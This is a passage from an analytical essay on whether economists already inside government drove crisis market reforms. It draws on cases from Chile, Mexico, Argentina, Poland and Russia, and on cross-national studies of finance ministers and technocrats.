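El Ladrillo recommended applying the whole programme at once. The economists who wrote it had already rejected gradual reform in 1970, when they argued with Alessandri's advisers. The junta had had this advice for a year and a half before Milton Friedman visited Chile in March 1975, met Pinochet and recommended a "shock" of this kind. Many people have credited or blamed Friedman for the programme because it followed within weeks of his visit.

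That is good evidence that the economists had settled on the policy before his visit, but weaker evidence that Pinochet had. The formal decision came afterwards, and a famous visitor may have helped the economists win an argument they had been losing inside the government.

### What the regime took and what it left

| Proposal in El Ladrillo | What the regime did |
|---|---|
| Value added tax | Adopted it at the end of 1974, with effect from March 1975 |
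| Single tariff of about 30 per cent | Went further, to 10 per cent on nearly all goods by 1979 |
| Regular small devaluations until inflation is low | Followed this at first, then fixed the peso to the dollar in 1979 |
| Pension funds that compete for savings | Passed the law in 1980 and started the system in 1981 |
| University fees at full cost, with loans | Introduced fees and loans in 1981 |
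| State ownership of the large copper mines | Kept it |
| Votes by workers on the future form of many state-run firms | Did not adopt it |
| Cash payments to bring everyone up to a minimum income | Adopted only narrower benefits |

Pension reform took seven years, and the plan changed in that time. El Ladrillo had proposed autonomous funds run by representatives of the savers, modeled on Chile's savings and loan associations. The 1980 law had private companies run the funds instead. By then ODEPLAN had worked on the reform for the government, so the plan no longer came only from outsiders.

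The regime was especially unreceptive to proposals to share power. For most manufacturing firms that the state had taken over and that could survive foreign competition, El Ladrillo proposed a binding majority vote in which workers would choose between managing the firm themselves and several kinds of private ownership. But Pinochet sold a large part of the confiscated banks and industries to entrepreneurs, as Guajardo Soto recounts. El Ladrillo also proposed a national wages commission with seats for workers, employers and government. The regime banned the main union federation and suspended collective bargaining until 1979.

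The minimum income in El Ladrillo resembles Friedman's negative income tax. The state would have paid the difference to families whose income per person was below a set level, although El Ladrillo also called for recipients to give their free time to community work or training.

### The crisis of 1982

When de Castro fixed the peso in June 1979, he departed from El Ladrillo, which he had helped write. Chilean prices kept rising faster than American ones, so at a fixed rate the dollar became cheaper in real terms each month. Imports grew, exporters lost money and companies borrowed heavily in dollars. El Ladrillo had attributed much the same mistake to earlier governments, and this time there were no high tariffs to hold back imports.

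Foreign lending then largely stopped. De Castro resisted a devaluation, and Pinochet replaced him in April 1982. The government devalued in June, output fell by about 14 per cent that year, and in January 1983 the state took control of several of the largest banks. It also temporarily raised tariffs. The regime resumed its market reforms in the second half of the decade, including privatisations that ODEPLAN had helped prepare, according to Huneeus.

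### Three crises, three positions

Whether these economists count as insiders depends on which crisis one considers. They were outsiders in the crisis that ended in the coup. Many had held technical posts in the public administration or state companies, but they had no influence over Allende's government. The coup created their opportunity, and they became crisis appointees. The 1969–70 programme certainly predated this crisis, but the group wrote the 1973 text during it.

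Merino complicates this because he was a serving admiral, so the group arguably had an ally inside the state, though not in a ministry, the central bank or the president's office. A defender of the strong form of the insider claim could widen "government" to include the armed forces, but would then have to show that Merino backed the programme before the crisis began. Neither de Castro nor Huneeus establishes that. If "government" excludes the armed forces, Chile in 1973 counts against the strong form.

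By the crisis of 1975, the same people had been insiders for eighteen months, working as advisers and planners. The government had been reluctant to follow their advice but adopted much of it when conditions worsened. This is one of the better cases for the insider claim, and an analyst who treated the whole period from 1973 as a single crisis would miss it. They were insiders again in 1982, but by then they were running economic policy and took the blame for the collapse. Being in office when a crisis begins seems to help people whose advice the government hasn't yet taken much more than it helps those whose policies have just failed.

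### An empty space, or an emptied one?

Several scholars argue that the economists succeeded because the military had no programme of its own. Guajardo Soto cites Markoff and Montecinos, who describe economists waiting for an opportunity and then offering their knowledge to officers who had no economic ideas. He also cites Valdés, who makes an exception for the navy because it had close ties to liberal economists. This fits the model of drafting control, in which a drafter gains most when nobody else has a text ready. The argument is weaker for the months after the coup, since the gradualists delayed the full programme until 1975.

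The regime also removed the economists' potential competitors by force. It dismissed dissenting professors, closed a centre at the University of Chile that studied Marxist theories of development, and purged the university's economics institute. It censored academic criticism of the reforms and suppressed elections for fifteen years. The economists therefore didn't have to win a public argument, and nobody could vote them out after the 1975 recession.

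De Castro gave a more flattering explanation. He wrote that many people wondered how armed forces used to extreme centralisation could have applied a free-market programme. He credited the commanders' vision and added that the chaos of the Allende years had made them easy to convince. But vision doesn't explain how the policy survived two deep recessions, and de Castro had served the government he was praising.

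Huneeus argues that politics explains the group's unity better than economics does. Many of the regime's economists were *gremialistas*, members of a conservative student and professional movement that the law professor Jaime Guzmán had founded at the Catholic University. They wanted to build a political force that could win elections when military rule ended. De Castro recalled in his prologue that Guzmán often joined the meetings on El Ladrillo, which offers some support for this view. If Huneeus is right, the regime trusted these economists partly because they shared its political aims, and an equally detailed programme from less sympathetic economists might not have become policy.

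Chile had attempted similar reforms before. In 1955, with inflation averaging more than 77 per cent, President Carlos Ibáñez hired the American consultants Julius Klein and Julien Saks, who recommended freer trade and prices, the sale of state companies and an overhaul of social security. Inflation fell to about 17 per cent by 1957, but there were strong protests, and the government did not renew the consultants' contract. Ibáñez had won an election and could not suppress opposition as Pinochet later did, which suggests that repression helped the later programme survive. But the consultants also had no equivalent of ODEPLAN to fill ministries with people who shared their views, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the later programme's survival was due to repression and how much to the posts its supporters held.

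## Were the economists who ran crisis reforms already in office?

Chile's free-market economists were outside government during the crisis of 1973 but held office by the crisis of 1975. Between 1987 and 1992, economists also ran emergency reforms in Mexico, Argentina, Poland and Russia. The Mexicans had risen through the ministries, while the Polish and Russian teams came from universities and research institutes after the crisis had begun. Argentina's Domingo Cavallo was already in government, as foreign minister, before he took charge of the economy.

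### Technocrats and technopols

A technocrat holds office because of technical expertise rather than votes. The word "technopol" dates from the early 1990s and is usually credited to Richard Feinberg, an American specialist on Latin America. Williamson (1994) made the term better known in *The political economy of policy reform*, using it for economists who take on political responsibility. Arias (1994), reviewing that book, describes a technopol as a technocrat who combines technical competence with political drive. Jorge Domínguez's collection *Technopols* (1997) includes studies of Cavallo and of Mexico's Pedro Aspe, and treats them as leaders who had to win support for their ideas as well as develop them.

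Other scholars distinguish more sharply between technocrats and technopols. Alexiadou (2018) cites Joignant's view that technopols have political resources that technocrats lack. She also quotes a strict definition of a technocrat as someone with relevant expertise who belongs to no party and has never held public office for one. Cavallo was not a technocrat by that definition, because he won a seat in Congress on the Peronist ticket in 1987. Leszek Balcerowicz, Poland's finance minister from 1989, was one at first but later led a party.

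None of these definitions depends on when a person entered government. A technopol may have spent ten years in a ministry or just joined it, so a study showing that technopols matter doesn't show that crises favour people who were already in government.

### Mexico

In August 1982 Mexico told its foreign creditors it could not keep up its payments. Its public-sector deficit that year was about 17 per cent of GDP, according to Gunatilaka's *Conditionality and the Political Economy of Policy Reform in Latin America* (1997). The first major response came on 1 September, when President José López Portillo nationalised the private banks. Miguel de la Madrid succeeded him in December and began to cut spending. Gunatilaka dates the country's decisive change of direction to 1982–83.

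Carlos Salinas had worked for de la Madrid in the budget ministry, but he spent the election year running the ruling party's policy institute, so strictly speaking he was outside government when the debt crisis broke. De la Madrid then made him budget minister, and he held the post for almost five years before running for president. Aspe, who had an economics doctorate from MIT, headed the national statistics institute and became an under-secretary in Salinas's ministry. He took over the ministry in October 1987 and was finance minister throughout Salinas's presidency, from 1988 to 1994.

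The crisis that best tests the insider claim came in late 1987, when Mexico's stock market crashed, the peso fell sharply and inflation reached about 160 per cent a year. On 15 December the government signed a pact with unions, farmers and employers. It combined limits on wages and prices with budget cuts, a nearly fixed exchange rate and faster tariff cuts. By 1989 inflation was down to about 20 per cent.

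Aspe was one of the pact's main designers, and he and his colleagues were clearly insiders. Only part of their plan was ready in advance. The government had been trying to reduce the deficit since 1983 and had been opening the economy to imports since 1985, so those parts of the pact extended existing policy. Officials worked out the bargain over wages and prices much later, and they could learn from Israel's successful stabilisation of 1985. Mexico was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, but Mexican officials designed the pact.

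### Argentina

Gunatilaka recounts that Argentina's governments had repeatedly failed to stop inflation because they could not close the budget deficit. In July 1989 alone, prices nearly tripled. Carlos Menem, a Peronist who had promised voters a large wage rise, took office that month, five months early. He reversed course, giving the economy ministry to executives from the grain-trading company Bunge y Born and starting to privatise state firms.

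Cavallo had run the research institute of the Fundación Mediterránea, which businessmen in the city of Córdoba had founded in 1977. There he assembled a group of economists and published proposals for freer trade and a smaller state. He also headed the central bank for a few weeks in 1982. Menem made him foreign minister in July 1989 and moved him to the economy ministry only at the end of January 1991, after two more ministers had failed and dealers were again selling the currency. Cavallo brought a large team from the foundation with him.

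Congress passed Cavallo's convertibility law on 27 March. It fixed the currency at 10,000 australes to the dollar and required the central bank to hold enough reserves to back the money it issued. Cavallo's general programme was years old by then, and Argentina had used a similar monetary rule before the First World War, but the law itself seems to have taken shape only around the time he took over the ministry. The IMF had doubts about the fixed rate but lent to support the programme later that year.

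Whether Cavallo counts as an insider depends on which crisis we mean. When hyperinflation began in 1989 he was a member of Congress, which doesn't make him an insider as defined here. By early 1991, when the currency came under pressure, he had been in the cabinet for eighteen months, but in a ministry with no responsibility for monetary policy. The cabinet post probably helped him by giving Menem time to judge his bias as an adviser, in Crawford and Sobel's sense of the term.

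### Poland

Balcerowicz began meeting with about ten other young economists in Warsaw in 1978. In 1980, expecting Poland to remain communist, they produced a plan to give state enterprises more independence. After the government imposed martial law in December 1981, the plan had no chance of being adopted, but members of the group kept discussing private ownership, foreign trade and how other countries had ended high inflation.

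In the summer of 1989 the trade union Solidarity won a partly free election, and prices began to rise by tens of per cent a month. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the new prime minister, offered the finance ministry to other economists before Balcerowicz, who took office on 12 September. Parliament passed the main laws at the end of December, and they took effect on 1 January 1990, 111 days after his appointment. The laws freed most prices, cut subsidies, restrained wages and let people exchange the zloty for foreign currency.

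Balcerowicz is close to a pure crisis appointee. The group's 1980 text was of little direct use, because it was about running a socialist economy better, and no one in 1980 could have set the exchange rate or the budget for 1990. His team wrote the actual programme in about three months, with help from the IMF and the American economist Jeffrey Sachs. The IMF's loan depended on agreed targets for the budget and credit, and Sachs had been advising Solidarity since the summer. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, calls Balcerowicz the programme's principal architect and Sachs its principal foreign adviser.

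Sachs and the political scientist Adam Przeworski later disagreed about the speed of the work. Sachs argued that in a deep crisis "there is simply no consensus to build upon", so reformers should act first and let agreement follow. Przeworski replied that the team had made the technical mistake of giving too little protection to people who lost their jobs, because it had not consulted those affected. According to Rodrik, support for the programme was high until May 1990, then fell in stages, and had collapsed by September 1993, when the former communists won the election. Sachs disputed the charge of neglect, pointing out that social spending rose from 10 to 21 per cent of national income between 1990 and 1993. Rodrik finds Przeworski's link between unemployment and lost support plausible but his statistics unconvincing, because they rest on at most twenty observations.

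### Russia

The Russian team had even less time. In August 1991 a failed coup by communist hardliners left the Soviet Union close to collapse, with shops empty and the budget out of control. Yegor Gaidar, who ran a small economic research institute in Moscow, gathered a group at a government country house that autumn to write a programme for Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin announced the main points on 28 October and brought Gaidar into the government in early November. The government freed most prices on 2 January 1992.

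Some members of the group had known one another since the early 1980s, when economists in Moscow and Leningrad held seminars on reform in Hungary and Yugoslavia. They shared a way of thinking, but their programme was new. The best-known existing text was the 500 Days plan of 1990, which Grigory Yavlinsky and others had written for a planned move to a market economy. In autumn 1991 Yavlinsky held a post on a committee managing the Soviet economy. But his plan assumed that the republics would keep a common economy, and the government he worked for was losing power to Yeltsin's. Like the State Department officials who planned for post-war Iraq, he worked in an office that no longer controlled the decision.

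Foreign advisers arrived late and had less to offer than in Poland. Sachs and others began working with the team towards the end of 1991, after Yeltsin had announced the outline of the reforms, and Russia did not join the IMF until June 1992. According to Arias, Sachs later blamed their failure mainly on insufficient foreign aid.

Insiders did much to undo the programme. The central bank answered to parliament rather than to Gaidar, and under Viktor Gerashchenko, a career Soviet banker, it lent freely to state enterprises from the summer of 1992. Juliet Johnson found that the bank had full legal and practical autonomy until mid-1993 and used it disastrously (summarised in Santiso, *Improving the Odds*, 2001). Gaidar lost his post in December 1992. Rodrik classes Russia's reform programme as weak and Poland's as strong. Inflation in 1994 was 336 per cent in Russia and 30 per cent in Poland.

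### Prepared teams and unfinished texts

| Country | Crisis | Earlier work | Entry into office | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Fall of the peso, late 1987 | Budget and trade policy since 1983 | Early 1980s | December 1987 |
| Argentina | Hyperinflation, 1989; run on the currency, early 1991 | Research institute, from 1977 | Cabinet, July 1989; economy ministry, January 1991 | March 1991 |
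| Poland | Near-hyperinflation, 1989 | Seminar group, from 1978 | September 1989 | December 1989 |
| Russia | Soviet collapse, from August 1991 | Seminars in the 1980s | November 1991 | January 1992 |

Mexico supports the insider claim, while Poland and Russia count against its strong form unless some official backed these economists' plans before the crisis. Poland had no obvious ally of this kind. Russia had a more plausible one in Yeltsin, who was president of the republic before the coup, but Gaidar's group had no programme then for him to support. That also makes Russia a poor test, because the claim is about prepared ideas. Argentina could count for or against the claim.

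In all four countries, the economists had worked more on preparing themselves than on drafting a programme. They had read the same work and argued about it for years, and they knew whom to put in which job. A group like this can write a programme in weeks, which equally able strangers would struggle to do. Friedman's advice to keep alternatives available therefore seems incomplete. A detailed plan such as 500 Days can go out of date in a year, and people who know how to write the next version are still useful then.

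The foreign contribution is harder to measure. Fourcade (2002) sets out two rival explanations of the market reforms of these decades, that lenders and powerful states forced them on weaker countries or that governments adopted policies that worked better. She associates the second view with an international community of economists, many of whom also helped carry out the reforms. Gunatilaka offers a way to tell the two apart, which is to separate the conditions a government accepts only for the money from those it would have met anyway. By that standard, the IMF imposed little of Argentina's convertibility law, which it had not asked for. In Poland it probably affected the numbers more than the direction, since Balcerowicz himself wanted a severe programme. The loan still mattered, because a finance minister can use a lender's deadline to hurry his colleagues.

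### Williamson's thirteen cases

Williamson commissioned thirteen case studies, from countries as different as Australia, Chile and Poland, to find out what makes economic reform possible. Technopols who had played leading parts in the reforms wrote the studies. He gave the contributors a list of sixteen hypotheses, which Rodrik reprints, although Williamson's conclusion mentions fifteen.

Some of the sixteen hypotheses concern circumstances: whether reform follows a crisis, whether foreign aid is important, and whether a new government enjoys a "honeymoon" before opposition builds. Others concern politics, such as the need for a solid legislative majority, a weak opposition or social consensus. A third group concerns tactics, including speed, use of the media, hiding intentions from the public and compensating the losers. The three about the reformers themselves are that reform needs a visionary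 leader, a coherent and united economic team, and economists in positions of political responsibility.

| Hypothesis | Result across the cases |
|---|---|
| Strong political base | Supported in all |
| Visionary leadership | Supported in all |
| Coherent economic team | Supported in all |
| Reform follows crisis | A frequent stimulus, but neither necessary nor sufficient |
| Economists in political office | Decisive in Mexico, Portugal and Poland; absent or irrelevant elsewhere |
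| Reform needs a dictatorship | Rejected |
| Reform needs a right-wing government | Rejected; Spain, Australia and New Zealand are counterexamples |
| Reform needs social consensus or direct compensation of losers | Rejected |

These verdicts follow Arias and are more clear-cut than Williamson's own. Williamson and the political scientist Stephan Haggard wrote in a concluding chapter that no generalisation was fully robust and that every case contained at least one partial counterexample. Rodrik reads this as an admission of defeat, though he agrees that the same three hypotheses received strong support. Later statistical work offers less support for the crisis hypothesis. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) found that financial crises had no significant effect on liberalisation in democracies.

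The hypothesis about economists in office is the closest to the insider claim, and it had less support than the hypothesis about teams. Among the cases where it did hold, Mexico's economists had been in the ministries for years, but Poland's had not. So even these cases show only that having an economist in charge can matter a great deal, not that it helps if the economist was in government before the crisis.

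The studies are also mostly about reforms that went ahead, so we can't see how often a coherent team with a visionary leader failed. The authors were also judging the importance of people like themselves. It is easy to call a team coherent or its leader visionary once a reform has worked, and an observer in late 1991 might well have called Gaidar's close-knit group coherent.

### Do leaders just choose the advice they want?

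If a president decides to free prices and then hires an economist who favours free prices, the economist is in office because of the decision. Menem turned towards privatisation and austerity eighteen months before he made Cavallo economy minister. Geddes suggests a more general version of this in *The Politics of Economic Liberalization*, a 1995 review of research. The people who lose most from market reform are often officials and party members who profit from state controls, so a change of government can make reform easier by removing them. New governments also appoint new experts, who may then get credit for reforms that the change of government made possible.

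In Venezuela, President Jaime Lusinchi set up a commission on reform of the state in 1984, and its members worked out a plan for voters to elect governors and mayors. According to Santiso, who draws on a study by Merilee Grindle, the plan had little support until 1988, when the presidential candidate Carlos Andrés Pérez made it a campaign promise. The commission's experts held official positions throughout those four years.

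Experts who tell a leader something unwelcome can quickly lose their influence, even during a crisis. Khoo's *Technocracy and Politics in a Trajectory of Conflict* gives two examples from the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Indonesia's economic technocrats had served President Soeharto for three decades. By the time they urged him to call in the IMF and introduce reforms, he had lost confidence in them, and they lost their access to him. In Malaysia, Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad disliked the central bank's response to the crisis and forced out its governor and deputy governor. Both groups were experienced insiders with relevant expertise. Khoo notes that leaders may value technocrats partly because they are easy to dispense with. Arias reports a related idea from Bates and Krueger's study of eight reforming countries, that politicians hand unpopular decisions to specialised agencies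 so that someone else takes the blame.

The objection explains the direction of policy better than its content. Menem wanted low inflation, but neither of the two teams he tried before Cavallo's produced a currency law like Cavallo's. Mazowiecki wanted a market economy, but he would presumably have got a different programme if one of the economists he approached first had accepted. Grindle reached a similar conclusion about political reforms in Venezuela, Bolivia and Argentina. Santiso reports her finding that politicians had several options in each case, and that the recommendations of teams appointed by the president help to explain which one they chose.

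Soeharto's earlier record also suggests that a crisis can change which insiders a leader listens to. For years his advisers included economists, who favoured open markets, and engineers, who wanted the state to build up national industries. Khoo describes how the engineers got their large projects in good times, and how the government shelved those projects and deregulated when money ran short. Policy shifted because economic conditions changed whose advice was useful to Soeharto. Holding a post or having his support can't explain the shifts, since the economists and the engineers had both.

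Turkey's elected government began to liberalise the economy in early 1980, and the army overthrew it later that year. Geddes points out that the generals kept the same economic team, and that the elected government of 1983 continued the policy. The generals may have kept these economists because they agreed with them, but they had not selected them, and the team's programme was already under way when the army took power.

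Technocrats can also keep some independence over long periods. Dargent (2014), in *Technocracy and Democracy in Latin America*, used hundreds of interviews to compare experts' influence over economic and health policy in Colombia from 1958 to 2011 and Peru from 1980 to 2011. He asked why these officials had considerable autonomy from politicians and business when they had neither voters of their own nor the job security of career civil servants. His book challenges the common view that their power comes only from presidents, companies or international lenders.

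Their expertise is part of the explanation, because a minister who can't judge a technical proposal has to accept it or go without, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The memory of past disasters probably protects economists in particular. President Alan García of Peru spent heavily and was very popular in 1985 and 1986, but the hyperinflation that followed gave his successors a strong reason not to overrule the finance ministry. A badly run health service does damage more slowly, and voters are less likely to trace it to one decision. Rival interests may also help economists, since each would rather leave a ministry to a neutral economist than see a competitor control it.

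## Do governments with more economists in office reform more?

The economists in the earlier cases are mostly known for reforms that went ahead. Several researchers have recorded the training and careers of finance ministers or central bank governors in a group of countries, including those who changed nothing. They generally find that governments with market-minded experts in these posts open their economies more or cut more spending. But governments that already want reform may appoint experts for that reason, and most of the studies can't fully separate the experts' effect from that of the government's existing wish to reform.

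### Opening capital accounts

From the 1970s, many emerging markets relaxed their limits on moving money into or out of the country for investment, which economists call opening the capital account. Chwieroth (2007), in *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets*, asked whether policymakers' training helped to explain this. He coded the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers and tested the idea on 29 countries from 1977 to 1999, with one observation per country per year and at most 667 in total.

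Chwieroth identified finance ministers and central bankers as "neoliberal", meaning strongly in favour of free markets, by where they had studied economics. Most people associate the label with Chicago, but his list, as cited in Christensen's *The Power of Economists within the State*, includes other leading American departments such as MIT, Harvard and Stanford. Governments were more likely to open the capital account when economists with this training held the main economic posts. Chwieroth attributed the result to coherent teams of such economists, and Williamson's case studies also strongly supported the hypothesis about teams.

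A degree is only a rough guide to what someone believes. Christensen objects that classifying people by their degrees leaves out anyone who adopted the ideas without attending the right university. Roger Douglas, who trained as an accountant, would not count as an economist. Christensen adds that if researchers treat education and ideas as the same thing, they can't use one to explain the other.

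### How selection distorts the comparison

The more serious difficulty is that governments don't choose ministers at random. In a hypothetical set of 200 governments, half want to reform. Most of those appoint an economist as finance minister, and most of the others don't. In both halves, having an economist raises the chance of reform by 10 percentage points.

| | Reforms with an economist | Reforms without one |
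|---|---|---|
| Willing governments | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Reluctant governments | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All governments | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Having an economist raises the reform rate by 10 points, but a researcher who can't tell which governments wanted reform sees only the bottom row, where the difference is 40 points. Selection accounts for the other 30, because even if the economists had made no difference, 50 of the governments with one would have reformed, compared with 20 of those without.

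Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose reluctant governments appoint economists to reassure investors, so that 80 reluctant governments have an economist but only 20 willing ones do. If the chances of reform within each group stay the same, 30 per cent of the governments with an economist reform, compared with 50 per cent of those without. Economists then appear to make reform less likely, although having one still raises the chance of reform by 10 percentage points in each group.

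Chwieroth recognised the problem and analysed the appointments as well as the reforms, checking whether a need for credibility, political interests or economic conditions explained who got the posts. This improves on a simple correlation, but a model of appointments can adjust only for reasons the researcher has measured. If a president privately decides to lift capital controls and then looks for a minister to do it, the decision may not appear in the data until the controls are lifted.

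### Do crises put economists in office?

In autumn 2008 Barack Obama, then a presidential candidate, asked Timothy Geithner, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whether he would consider becoming Treasury secretary. Geithner replied that he lacked the political skills, but Obama appointed him anyway. The financial crisis might explain the choice, but so might Obama's party, since leaders on the left often have more trouble winning investors' confidence.

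Hallerberg and Wehner (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *When do you get economists as policy-makers?* They collected data on the education and earlier careers of 427 leaders, 537 finance ministers and 212 central bank heads in 40 democracies between 1973 and 2010. In the average country, the finance minister had a master's degree or doctorate in economics 42 per cent of the time and a doctorate 23 per cent of the time. Ten countries never had a finance minister with an economics doctorate. Central bank heads had these degrees more often.

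They then estimated how the chance of appointing each kind of person varied with the leader's party and whether there was a banking crisis. Their method mainly compares each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries such as Chile and Britain don't affect the results. It also accounts for changes from decade to decade, because doctorates became more common.

| Finance minister's background | Change if the leader's party is far left rather than far right | Change during a banking crisis |
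|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in economics | 19 points more likely | No clear effect |
| Earlier work in a central bank | 22 points more likely | No clear effect |
| Earlier work in private finance | 28 points less likely | 10 points less likely |

Crises made leaders less likely to appoint bankers, but not more likely to appoint economists. An earlier summary by Hallerberg and Wehner (2013) reported that leaders were 22 per cent more likely to appoint a central bank head with an economics doctorate during a banking crisis. In the final article, a similar result appears only with a broader definition of a banking crisis.

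Failing to find a crisis effect is weak evidence that there is none. Only about 12 per cent of the appointments, roughly 65 finance ministers and 25 central bank heads, took place during a banking crisis under the main definition, so an effect would have to be large to show up clearly. The party effects also look bigger than they would be in practice, because they compare the two ends of the political scale. Moving half that distance changes the chance of a finance minister with a doctorate by about 9.5 percentage points.

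The result about left-wing leaders makes the second version of the imaginary example more plausible. If leaders whose parties are less keen on market reform appoint more economists, a simple correlation could understate how much those economists contribute to reform. But this may apply mainly to newer democracies, because the results about education disappeared when Hallerberg and Wehner restricted the sample to long-standing members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

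They also found that leaders with advanced training in economics were 24 percentage points less likely to choose a central bank head who had it too. A government may therefore have plenty of expertise even if one senior official has none, and a study that counts economists in a single office can miss this.

### Experts with no voters to please

Prime ministers may instead value technocrats in a crisis because technocrats don't have to win the next election. Alexiadou and Gunaydin (2018), in *Commitment or Expertise?*, studied finance ministers in 13 West European democracies since 1980. They counted someone as a technocrat only if that person had relevant professional experience and had never held elected office. After the 2008 financial crisis, the share of finance ministers who were technocrats rose from 10 to 26 per cent. The number of elected politicians with economic expertise grew much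 less.

Alexiadou and Gunaydin argue that a minister's success depends on effort as well as ability. An elected minister may know how to cut a deficit but hold back because voters will punish the cuts. A technocrat who expects to return to a university or a bank has less to lose. If this is right, technocrats should be especially useful in countries where candidates depend on personal votes rather than on their party, because politicians there have the most reason to avoid blame. Alexiadou and Gunaydin found that the odds of appointing a technocrat were twice as high in those countries, and that during crises the odds of appointing an experienced politician were seven times lower there. A shortage of expertise alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, so they concluded that prime ministers mainly wanted commitment to reform.

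This can be true even if Hallerberg and Wehner are right that crises don't bring in more economists. A politician with a doctorate counts as an economist in their data but not as a technocrat. Their data also end in 2010, before Greece and Italy formed governments led by technocrats in 2011. Crises may change finance ministers' political experience more than their knowledge of economics.

In *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy*, Alexiadou reports that an earlier conference paper, written with Gunaydin, linked technocrat finance ministers in West European countries to cuts in social spending, even after allowing for financial crises. In *Technocrats in Cabinets*, which uses about twenty-five years of European data, Alexiadou found more welfare cuts and more labour-market liberalisation under technocrats than under elected experts or other party politicians, especially in economic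 crises. Technocrats and elected experts both have relevant knowledge, so expertise alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

It doesn't solve the selection problem, though. If prime ministers choose technocrats because they have already decided on painful reforms, as Alexiadou and Gunaydin argue, we would expect more cuts under technocrats whether or not the technocrats contributed anything. Alexiadou leaves open how much of the effect comes from the ministers' own preferences and how much from voters' reaction to a severe crisis.

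Aart Jan de Geus, a Dutch employment minister in the early 2000s, shows that both explanations can be true of one person. He came from a Christian trade union and was not a member of parliament. He told Alexiadou that the prime minister had explicitly asked him to deliver reforms that older Christian Democrats disliked, so the government had decided on the direction before he arrived. But he also thought he had succeeded in reforming disability benefits because he owed nothing to anyone in politics and personal attacks didn't stop him. A more cautious minister with the same instructions might have given up.

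Alexiadou describes a 2017 study by Stephen Kaplan of economic advisers in sixteen Latin American countries since the 1960s. Advisers here include ministers and central bank governors as well as presidential aides. Governments, mostly left-leaning ones, tended to appoint orthodox economists in downturns and then tighten their budgets. In good times, left-wing governments more often chose economists who cared more about growth than stability. So a government can have many economists and still not want market reform. This evidence has a similar gap, though, because a downturn also puts direct pressure on the budget, and some of the tightening would probably have happened under any minister.

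More recent data also count against a simple link between experts in office and reform. *Navigating the treacherous political economy of structural reform* (2024), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found that liberalisation had slowed markedly since the 1990s in both advanced and developing countries. Technocrats became more common in West European finance ministries after 2008, when that slowdown was well under way. Governments may have had fewer controls left to remove, or voters may have become more hostile to reform. Either way, studies that mainly cover the 1980s and 1990s may exaggerate what economists in office would achieve now, because many governments were liberalising then anyway.

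### Tax reform in four small countries

Christensen compared tax policy from 1980 to 2010 in New Zealand, Ireland, Norway and Denmark. He argued that reform depended a good deal on how firmly economists had established themselves in the civil service, where officials may stay for decades while ministers change. The reforms he studied lower tax rates, remove deductions and exemptions, and treat different kinds of income more equally, all of which a government can do without reducing its revenue.

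New Zealand went furthest. Norway passed a more moderate reform in 1992, while Denmark resisted for much longer. In 2009 taxes on labour took 63 per cent of the last krone earned by a Danish worker on slightly more than average pay, compared with about 51 per cent in Norway and a little over half the Danish share in New Zealand. Ireland did nearly the opposite of what economists recommended. It gave special tax breaks for building hotels, car parks and sports clinics, which helped to fuel its property boom.

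Christensen chose the countries in pairs. New Zealand and Ireland both have English-speaking cultures, lightly regulated economies and limited welfare states, while Norway and Denmark have Scandinavian cultures and generous welfare states. Each pair had one reformer and one laggard, so the shared features can't explain the difference. Economists held central positions in the bureaucracies of New Zealand and Norway, but their position was much weaker in Ireland, where the civil service was made up of generalists.

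He addresses the selection problem with the history of these positions. Governments gave them to economists after the Second World War to manage demand, and most of those economists were Keynesians. The ministries kept recruiting economics graduates, who by the 1970s and 1980s had learned to prefer low tax rates and few exemptions. A government that hired Keynesians in the 1950s can't have done so because it wanted this kind of tax reform thirty years later. This rules out the most obvious form of selection more convincingly than a statistical adjustment does. But some older difference between the countries could still have led some of them both to hire economists early and to reform later.

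Christensen also traced the decisions themselves, using official documents and nearly eighty interviews with ministers, officials, academics, and business and union representatives. He looked for evidence of what the officials wanted at first, how they pressed for it, and whether politicians changed their minds. He didn't count officials as imposing their preferences if they only filled in the details of a politician's incomplete plan. This demanding test may miss some of the influence officials have by controlling the drafting, which doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind.

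Four cases are limited evidence. Christensen conducted the interviews between 2009 and 2011, so people were often recalling events from twenty or more years earlier. He acknowledges that experts may win over politicians more easily in small countries, where policymakers know one another well. The comparison between New Zealand and Ireland is also weakened because New Zealand's governments, unlike those of the other three countries, usually had a majority of their own and could pass reforms more easily. Norway helps address this problem because it reformed without that advantage.

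Christensen's comparison is more relevant to the insider claim than the studies of ministers are, because career officials are already in place when a crisis begins. But it covers thirty years of tax policy rather than emergencies, and it compares countries where economists had strong positions inside government with countries where they had weak ones. Christensen expects officials to have more direct influence than outside researchers because they have better access to politicians and help draft policy, but he didn't test insiders' proposals against outsiders'.

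### The missing plans

Chwieroth, Hallerberg and Wehner, and Alexiadou and Gunaydin recorded policymakers' degrees and careers, but not whether anyone had a written proposal ready before a crisis or where its author was working at the time. For New Zealand in 1984, data of this kind would include Douglas's arrival as finance minister but not the briefing the Treasury had ready for him.

Even the career data don't show who was already inside government when a crisis began. Hallerberg and Wehner recorded whether a finance minister had been an economics professor or had worked in a central bank or private finance. They had no separate measure of earlier work in the finance ministry, and a minister's central bank job could have ended twenty years before the crisis. Alexiadou and Gunaydin's technocrats include people whom prime ministers appointed because of a crisis, who aren't insiders as defined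 here.

A closer test would take every written proposal available when a crisis began, including the rejected ones, and record who in government, if anyone, already backed it and how much of it became law. Researchers would also need evidence of what the leader wanted before the crisis, such as a manifesto or speeches, so they could compare insiders' and outsiders' plans under leaders equally willing to act.

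## What happens when a community of experts staffs national ministries?

Most of the studies of finance ministers can't distinguish a minister who arrives alone from one who belongs to a group that has already agreed on a diagnosis and a remedy. In the late 1980s the political scientist Peter Haas began to study such groups, mostly scientists and economists working on problems that cross borders. He argued that their influence lasts when their members gain posts in government. But in his account members often gain these posts after a crisis has driven leaders to ask for help, whereas the insider claim requires them to be in government before the crisis.

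### Haas's definition and sequence

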